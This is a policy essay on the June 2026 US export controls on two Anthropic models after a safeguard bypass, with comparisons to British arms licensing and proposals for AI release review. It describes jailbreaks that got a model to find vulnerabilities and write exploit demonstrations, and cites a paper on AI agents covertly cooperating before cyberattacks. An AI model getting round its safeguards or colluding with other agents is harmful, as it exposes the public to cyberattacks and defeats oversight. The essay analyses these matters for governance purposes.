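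A year without a disaster would not show that the company had estimated the risk correctly. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4% chance that a state would use AI in an attack that disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. No such attack happened, but that was the likely result whether the true chance was 4% or 0.4%. The company should therefore reopen a decision based on facts it can observe before a disaster, such as a stolen file or a filter that has stopped working.

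## When the United States required export licences for two AI models

Heron's developer could choose a form of release without anyone's permission. But in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain an export licence before any foreign national used either model. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

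### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how the vulnerability could be exploited.

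In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the bypass. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had tense calls with officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The administration says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

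Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a licence. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

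Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he wrote in a second letter that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

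On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. At the same time, Anthropic publicly committed to giving the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also committed to telling officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, contributing staff and computing power to joint research, and working towards a voluntary industry standard.

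It is unclear whether these promises were formal conditions for lifting the controls. The letter of 26 June had already mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could use Mythos 5. Officials therefore kept some influence over access after the legal requirement had ended.

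### Two accounts of the bypass

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said at first it had received only verbal evidence of it. After reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, it published a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which the model's filters blocked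 only as a precaution.

This is a fairly good marginal-risk argument because it compares the specific help the bypass produced with what other models provide. If a criminal could get the same code from several other models, switching off Fable 5 denied them very little. But the comparison covers only the examples in the Amazon report. A method that reveals easy flaws might also reveal difficult ones, which would matter much more. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any of the model's unique hacking abilities. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong, but this is the company's account of a government assessment.

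Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If one attempt in 100 got through and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. A provider can also close an account that keeps triggering the filter. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

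Someone was always likely to find another jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had itself bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within hours in a simple conversation, and within days in longer automated tasks. In April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but the US government did not impose export controls on that model. A bypass alone was therefore a poor reason to shut down Fable 5, and the government needed evidence that this particular bypass was unusually dangerous.

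The public evidence favours Anthropic's account. But officials may have had secret evidence, and on 12 June they did not have the tests that Anthropic completed over the next two weeks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent comparison in July, found that Fable 5's safeguards held while those of two rival models each broke for under $300, but Anthropic had added its new classifier by then.

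### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, they often precede broader public restrictions.

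Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

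The letter's application to people inside the United States depended on the deemed export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company in Ohio shows controlled blueprints to a German engineer who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to Germany. However, the rule applies only if controlled technology or source code is released, and a person who uses Fable 5 receives answers to questions without seeing the model's weights or source code.

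BIS had previously treated this kind of access as outside its rules. It said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A 2016 rule added that potential access to technology alone is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although a bill cannot settle what existing law means.

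The government could make at least two arguments in reply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects it to cite the risk of distillation, or training another model on Fable 5's answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a model's answers a controlled release.

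The second argument is that the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology, which includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for building attack software might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this plausible but notes that it would cover only dangerous answers. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers to justify blocking all foreign access, so the legal case would depend on the disputed facts about the bypass. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models but did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use.

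The January 2025 rule on closed model weights had come closer to a published control on models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and later repealed it. Even an enforced control on weights would not have affected ordinary users, because Fable 5's weights stayed on the provider's servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, and Rozenshtein points out that these might have included some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

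Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company accused the government of exceeding its powers under export control law. The government lifted the licence requirement a week later, which removed most of the practical reason for the case, and no ruling appears to have followed.

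The government seems to have fairly strong authority over foreign employees who handle the weights, but weak authority under the existing rules over people who only send prompts. Unless Congress passes the remote access bill or a court decides otherwise, the next provider to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty. The November 2026 rule on data centres largely avoids this problem, because BIS controls the supply of the chips and does not have to treat their remote use as an export.

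### The June letters and an arms assessment

The British company selling 200 weapon sights can read the officials' criteria before it applies. Anthropic and other developers had no published criteria showing which hacking abilities would lead to a licence requirement, or how bad a bypass had to be. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what standards and evidence he had used, whether the same ability existed in models that remained on sale, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

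BIS could have published criteria without naming a company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category of its control list to list the technical characteristics that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its model was covered. The White House has since completed a framework for the voluntary federal review of new models, but *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not releasing it publicly.

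The first letter also named no end user. A British hospital testing Fable 5 needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence service, although the regulation Lutnick cited is about users like the intelligence service. Anthropic could in theory have applied for individual licences, but it had deployed its models to hundreds of millions of people. The second letter was much closer to an arms licence because it approved listed organisations. That also explains why the government restored Mythos 5 first, despite its weaker safeguards. Officials could examine 100 organisations, but they knew almost nothing about Fable 5's users.

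This makes the initial ban on Mythos 5 harder to understand. The Amazon report concerned the filters on Fable 5, and Mythos 5 was available only to partners Anthropic had already selected. A way round Fable 5's filters was no evidence that those partners would misuse Mythos 5 or pass it on. Officials might have worried about how well Anthropic had checked its foreign partners, but the published accounts of the letter do not mention such a concern.

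The regulation's standard of proof, an "unacceptable risk", is about as vague as "clear risk" in British law. But British courts have required evidence for a finding of clear risk, and in the 2019 Yemen case the government had to try to assess the most important facts. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done this analysis itself, he said another part of the department handled assessments and cited CAISI. If CAISI did assess the bypass before 12 June, publishing even a summary would have answered much of the criticism.

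On mitigation, the administration has a better defence. A senior official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after spending hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. If so, the government sought a remedy before it imposed the restriction. But a few hours was very little time for Anthropic to reproduce the bypass and train a new filter, especially if it had received the evidence only verbally. Officials could have asked for a less drastic measure in the meantime. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic might have sent a much wider range of security requests to that model until it had a better filter. Some dangerous requests would still have got through, and programmers would have been annoyed, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

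The weakest part of the procedure was how the government explained its decision. The first letter cited the law but, according to NewsTimes, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The government did not publish the letter, and its wording became public only after Reuters and then Bloomberg obtained copies. Dutch ministers also kept their F-35 assessment secret, but they told parliament why they had maintained the export ban. Without reasons, it was difficult to tell whether the US government was treating Anthropic like its competitors. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June restrictions and said they vindicated that decision. Neither the designation nor Hegseth's comments establish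 that the restrictions were a punishment, but published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

The procedure also involved fewer checks than ordinary licensing. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for dual-use exports. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not require their formal approval, and that no interagency review took place here. The House members asked whether the law on emerging technology still required such a review and public notice.

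### The case for acting quickly

The government made many of these departures from normal procedure because it thought it was dealing with an emergency. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and anyone who knew the technique could use it immediately. A public consultation would have taken months. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks said, attackers could have used that time to find flaws in hospitals and power grids. Publishing a detailed explanation might also have helped them reproduce the bypass.

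A mistaken suspension of a hosted model is also easier to correct than a mistaken arms sale, because the provider can restore access within a day. This is a good reason to let a government suspend a hosted model before completing a full assessment. Earlier that month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessment found unacceptable risks. Anthropic's objection on 12 June was to the process, which it said should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

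Urgency justifies a short suspension better than an indefinite one. The letter applied "until further notice", so the government had no deadline to justify or lift the restriction. A seven-day limit, renewable only with written reasons and a review by the other departments, would have let the government act just as fast. Officials would also have had to compare Fable 5 with other models early in the dispute.

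Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts objected that the suspension made people less safe. In an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, they said Anthropic's models were "quite good at finding flaws" but not uniquely good, and that security teams used several other models for the same work every day. They also said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. In their view, the government had taken the best tools away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

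However, if other models do the same work, defenders could switch to them, just as attackers could. Switching was harder for defenders who used Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given these partners access because it trusted them to use the model for defence, and they could not fully replace it. Defenders who used Fable 5 probably lost less, since its filters already blocked most penetration testing and searches for the most difficult flaws. They had been able to use it to repair known flaws, analyse malicious software and investigate attacks, and another model may have been good enough for those tasks.

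The suspension also affected America's allies. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were using. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called it a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology. Similarly, an arms exporter that cuts off spare parts may lose the customer's next aircraft order. Britain gave great weight to its partners' confidence when it exempted F-35 parts. There is no public sign that Commerce gave allied users comparable consideration before 12 June.

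### A common score for safeguard bypasses

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger partly because they had no shared way to measure it. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published a more detailed version soon afterwards, which SecurityBrief UK covered on 3 July. An assessor would score a bypass on four measures.

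| Measure | What would raise the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass gives attackers much more help than existing tools and models do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | An attacker can easily find or obtain the technique |

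The assessor adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

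Applying the method to the Amazon report would at least have identified what the two sides needed to test. The capability gain was zero or close to it on Anthropic's account, because weaker models could do the same things, but high on Sacks's. CAISI could have given the same tasks to other available models and compared the results. This would probably have taken much less than 18 days, and the answer would have been relevant to whether the risk was "unacceptable".

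Anthropic's score has two weaknesses as a standard for export controls. The first is that it gives a bypass zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it secret. That is sensible when the attackers are ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service may have the specialists and the time. The letter of 12 June was reportedly about foreign military intelligence, and *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) names China and Russia as examples. The government would need to score the bypass for the attacker it was worried about, much as Zhang proposes for capability tests.

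The other weakness is that capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover it before anyone else would have been severe, but the same bypass would score zero now because every security scanner detects the flaw. In this case the score falls because defenders have caught up, but it would also fall if a competitor released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, which would make nobody safer. An assessor should record which of these reasons explains a low score.

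CNAS proposed a rival method on 26 June. It also has four measures: how many kinds of request the bypass works for, whether it works in long automated tasks as well as single answers, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The more important difference is that the government would do the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each bypass, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government would then match its response to the danger, from a repair to identity checks to a shutdown. This would be closer to arms licensing than having a company score its own product, and it would put milder measures before refusal.

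Any such process depends on researchers reporting what they find. Anthropic opened a public channel for reports of hacking-related bypasses of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel because researchers do not have to sign a secrecy agreement and can report the same technique to other companies. However, the channel does not pay researchers or cover biological and chemical weapons. The article says most developers exclude bypasses from their reporting programmes.

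The idea of a common score has survived. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system for bypasses. The system resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws, and accounts for capability gain, scope and ease of use. It is still an industry proposal, so it does not bind BIS. To make it an evidentiary standard, the government would have to specify what score justifies a licence requirement and have someone other than the developer assign the scores.

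## Who decides and who can check the decision

Moving a release decision from a developer to the government helps only if the government has less reason to favour release. Governments have licensed arms exports for decades, and many want the sales almost as much as the manufacturers do.

### Why arms licensing rarely stops a sale

The British minister who decides on export licences also runs the department that promotes trade. *Missing in Action* (Stavrianakis, 2022), a study of British arms sales to countries at war, describes a unit for promoting arms exports that then sat in the same department as the licensing staff. The British government also contracts BAE Systems, its largest arms supplier, to equip Saudi Arabia on Britain's behalf, so it is approving its own policy when it licenses those exports. Robin Cook, a former Foreign Secretary, recalled that BAE's chairman "appeared to have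 the key to the garden door to No 10", the prime minister's office.

A minister can overrule officials who object to arms sales. In early 2016 the head of Britain's export control organisation told the business secretary, Sajid Javid, that arms sales to Saudi Arabia should stop because of the air war in Yemen. According to Just Security's *Contortions in the UK’s Arms Export Regime*, Javid chose to wait for new evidence of a clear risk.

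The UK government rarely refuses export licences. In 2025 it refused 508 individual licences, or 3.6% of the applications it decided, compared with 611 (4.6%) in 2024. Both percentages count applications for goods that turned out not to need a licence. Without those applications, the 2025 rate would be about 4.6%. The law firm Cooley (2025) notes that refusals of standard licences in 2024 were about twice the annual average for 2008 to 2023, and that most were for exports to China.

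A low refusal rate is weak evidence of leniency, because companies seldom spend time on applications they expect to be refused. The reasons for refusal are more informative, although one refusal can have several.

| Reason for refusal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of diversion | 321 | 486 | 437 |
| Military use of unlisted goods (a catch-all control) | 447 | 296 | 194 |
| Security of Britain and its allies | 175 | 180 | 113 |
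| Repression or serious violations of humanitarian law | 22 | 39 | 35 |

In 2025 officials cited diversion in 86% of refusals, and repression or violations of humanitarian law in 7%. They seem much more willing to refuse a sale because the goods might reach the wrong customer than because an accepted customer might misuse them. But the figures cover both weapons and dual-use goods such as machine tools, which are less likely than missiles to raise concerns about the laws of war. The figures therefore can't show how strict the government is with armies.

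Exporters can appeal against a refusal, though 87 of the 91 appeals completed in 2025 failed. Nobody has an equivalent right to appeal against an approval. A campaigner who objects to a sale must first find out about it and then go to court. Stavrianakis points out that the official data do not identify the particular weapons, the end-user or the company. Some open licences have no limit on quantity or value. The UK government is still working on a way to publish how much exporters ship under their licences.

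Courts can demand more information, but they usually leave the final judgement to ministers. In the Yemen litigation, for example, judges based the final ruling partly on evidence that the campaigners could not see. Stavrianakis, writing in The Independent before the 2019 appeal, criticised the High Court for deferring to the government and relying on secret information. Judges have a reasonable argument for restraint, since ministers have more expertise in foreign policy and answer to voters. That argument is weaker when the reasons for a decision are secret, because voters cannot judge them either.

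Parliament and the other members of the Arms Trade Treaty are also weak checks. In 2022 the British parliamentary committee on arms exports had no dedicated staff and drew its members from four other committees. The treaty has no enforcement body, and until 2024 its members mostly discussed hypothetical cases at their meetings. A few states had criticised particular transfers, including arms for use in Yemen and Ukraine, but no inquiry followed. In February 2024 members held their first session on arms transfers to a current conflict, the war between Israel and Hamas, but had too little time for a sustained discussion. A 2025 session on how international court rulings affect export decisions also ended without further action.

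### Stavrianakis's argument and the reply

Stavrianakis thinks these failures are part of how the system works. In *Requiem for Risk* (2019) she calls British risk assessment a "permissive technology", meaning that officials use it to let exports go ahead. She argues that they do this partly by systematically not finding out about violations. The Ministry of Defence's database of Yemen strikes fits that description well, because nobody ever filled in the box for breaches of humanitarian law.

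Her 2022 study describes how this happens over a longer period. Officials treat each round of violence as if it had no history. After a ceasefire, they conclude there is no longer a clear risk, and the buyer restocks for the next round. If a sale becomes controversial, the government reviews its procedure without changing its policy, then cites the review as a reason to continue selling. Ministers can also answer almost any proposal for a general limit by saying they decide case by case. On this account, the assessment mainly protects the government from criticism.

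Stavrianakis supports this with four cases: British sales to India and Pakistan during the Kashmir conflict, to Sri Lanka during its civil war, to Israel, and to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. Exports continued in each case despite documented violations. The cases are good evidence that the criteria often fail during wars, when they matter most, but weaker evidence about the criteria's overall effect. She chose the cases to illustrate British policy, and a study of actual exports misses sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

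The main reply, which Stavrianakis concedes, is that written criteria give critics something to enforce. Campaign Against Arms Trade won its 2019 appeal because the British rules required ministers to assess whether there was a clear risk. Much of what is known about how officials had worked came out in the litigation. Without the criteria, ministers could simply have said that the sales were in the national interest.

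But the government approved the Saudi licences again after officials assessed the past strikes. After the ruling, it had told Parliament that its criteria "have stood the test of time", according to Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary answers. It rewrote the criteria in 2021, and AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence, says the new version gives ministers more discretion. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *UK Arms Trade and Risk Assessment* warns that a series of court and government decisions has cast doubt on the power to challenge exports.

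Both sides seem partly right. The criteria did little to stop the sales Stavrianakis studied, but they made it possible to expose how officials had reached their decisions. They would be more useful if outsiders could learn about approvals sooner and the government could not rewrite the rules so easily.

### Companies that assess themselves

An AI developer has a more direct conflict of interest than a trade minister. It usually chooses the tests, sets the threshold, decides whether the model has passed, and earns money from the release. Its staff may be careful and honest, but they know a rival could launch a similar product within months. The developer also controls most of the evidence an outsider would need to challenge the decision.

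Some developers accept that this is a problem. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Amodei, who called in June 2026 for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The US government had just set up a much narrower, voluntary review.

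### The federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

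A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise officials to block a release, and it explicitly rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models.

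The review concentrates on hacking, so a model that was mainly dangerous for its knowledge of biology might not qualify. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking abilities, but it is an awkward choice because it breaks into foreign networks itself and may want the same abilities for its own work. British defence officials have a comparable conflict of interest when they advise on exports to a military partner.

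The White House finished the framework on 1 August and showed it only to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. The administration later declined to give important documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement they had reached in September after a freedom of information lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

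Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to do well on them and show attackers what to look for, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret. It does not justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the kinds of model covered. Britain, for example, publishes its arms export licensing criteria but not its intelligence on each buyer.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that American open-weight models are exempt from the White House review, a day after the White House showed companies the framework. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relays American press reports that the review covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably be covered, but companies and officials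 might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Open-weight models could come under review later if their abilities improved sharply.

The exemption makes some sense if American open models are well behind the closed ones, since reviewers have limited time. As a general rule it is backwards, because open releases can't be undone and so should have priority for review beforehand.

### How voluntary the review is

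Reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that the government had more influence over releases than the order gives it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. One said companies would need explicit government approval for their early-access partners. OpenAI had already limited access to new models in June at the government's request. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

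Both accounts may be accurate in a narrow sense. A company can be legally free to refuse a request but have good reason to fear the consequences. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, argues that the possibility of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the review. Cooperation did not reliably protect companies either, since Anthropic had previewed its model for the government before the June letters. The firm also notes that the government wants broad freedom to use AI for its own purposes, including warfare. Officials who buy models may therefore be reviewing companies they are negotiating with.

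Informal influence avoids some of the delay of licensing, but it doesn't leave the record that licensing does. A British exporter that is refused a licence can appeal against the refusal. A developer that narrows a release after a telephone call may have nothing to appeal against, and a hospital that loses access may never learn who made the decision.

The government's technical advice may be losing independence too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name, were reporting informally to a White House office. This makes it harder to treat the centre as a neutral judge between the White House and a company it dislikes, though it does not prove that anyone changed a finding.

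### Duties in Europe and the states

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the largest risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them by demanding documents, evaluating a model, having it restricted or withdrawn, or fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

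A developer still does not need the Commission's permission before release. It assesses its own model, and the Commission can check the assessment and punish failures. This is quicker than licensing and works reasonably well for hosted models. It works less well for open weights, because a fine may deter later careless releases but cannot undo one that has already happened.

California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. These rules make it harder for a company to ignore its framework in private. But the company still writes the framework, so it may satisfy the law by following a weak one.

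Congress has considered replacing the state rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A later Senate draft would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

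### The case for a licensing law

The most detailed proposal is *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), which calls on Congress to create an independent review agency. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to complete a 30-day review with outside validation and written findings. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published an independently validated justification within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and courts could review the result.

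The agency could require a patch for a narrow jailbreak, or limited access and better monitoring for a moderate risk, and keep emergency orders for the worst cases. Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would have tested the model before release and would only be checking whether the new claim was true.

Critics say the industry would capture such an agency, or the president would politicise it. Rasser replies that the June shutdown began with a private report from a competitor to a cabinet secretary, so the system is already open to capture. To reduce the danger, he proposes fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and industry, several competing evaluators, and public funding instead of industry fees. Congress would also have to renew the agency periodically.

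Rasser goes too far when he says that any risk of capture would be "strictly less" than it is now. An informal system makes occasional arbitrary decisions, but a captured agency could approve every dangerous model from a favoured company and delay smaller rivals' models for years. His safeguards make this less likely, but they would need funding. The existing federal testing centre had about 30 staff in July 2026 and had received roughly $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

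### The First Amendment

A US licensing law would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require speakers to get permission in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law can restrict dangerous weights because of what they do, since weights generally express nothing. Courts have upheld similar restrictions even on source code, which people can read. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of human expression, so laws restricting them should arguably face strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling purpose by narrow means. The first argument seems stronger for a rule about attack software, and the second for a rule that restricts a model because of the opinions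 it produces.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that Congress should build in free-speech protections without waiting for courts to settle how the First Amendment applies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly finds that the First Amendment may protect some aspects of models without ruling out regulation. A cautious licensing law would set clear standards for approval, require prompt decisions, give applicants access to a court and make the government justify a refusal.

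These safeguards would have prevented much of what went wrong in June 2026, but they mainly protect the applicant. A developer could make the government prove its case before a judge if it refused a release, but the people at risk would have no matching right if it approved one on poor evidence. A law with only these protections would have the same imbalance as British arms licensing, where exporters can appeal but the likely victims have to find another way to bring a case.

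### The case against licensing

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) opposes any regulation of models and open weights, and argues that governments should punish harmful conduct instead. On this view, a bank robber's use of a car is no reason to license every car. The argument works well for common crimes that police can investigate, but it is much less convincing for a biological attack, where punishment would come after the deaths, if investigators ever found the attacker.

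A more practical objection is foreign competition, since a US licence would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model of similar ability. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, David Sacks warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". Rasser answers that most of a 30-day review could run alongside tests that developers already do, and that customers might value a government certificate. That is plausible for a large company with a testing department, but a university group or start-up might have to wait and pay for work it would not otherwise do. A law could limit this burden by covering only models above a high capability threshold.

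R Street objects that export controls depend on physical goods and inspections, which a cloud service lacks. Even a provider that correctly identified every foreign user could not stop an American from passing on a model's answers. It also warns that any future administration could use the June precedent against a company it found inconvenient. Both points are strong objections to controls based on nationality, but weaker objections to a review of the model itself, which does not require the provider to know who every user is. Much of R Street's criticism concerns the lack of notice and the unpublished criteria, which a good statute could correct.

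A government hostile to a company could still abuse the system by finding reasons to delay its licence. But the June letters showed that a government can restrict a model without a licensing law. Opponents of licensing therefore have to explain how they would limit those existing powers as well.

### Which parts of arms licensing would help

Licensing AI releases like arms exports would help with the problem of developers assessing their own products, mainly because someone who does not own the product would make the decision, using information the applicant has to supply. A developer could not choose only favourable tests and then declare that it had passed. Published criteria would let outsiders compare the decision with the rules, as campaigners did in the Yemen case.

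The Commerce Department promotes American exports, so putting an AI licensing agency under it would repeat the British conflict of interest. Stavrianakis recommends moving arms licensing to a part of government more committed to control, and that recommendation would apply here too. An independent agency could take advice from Commerce and the NSA without letting either make the decision.

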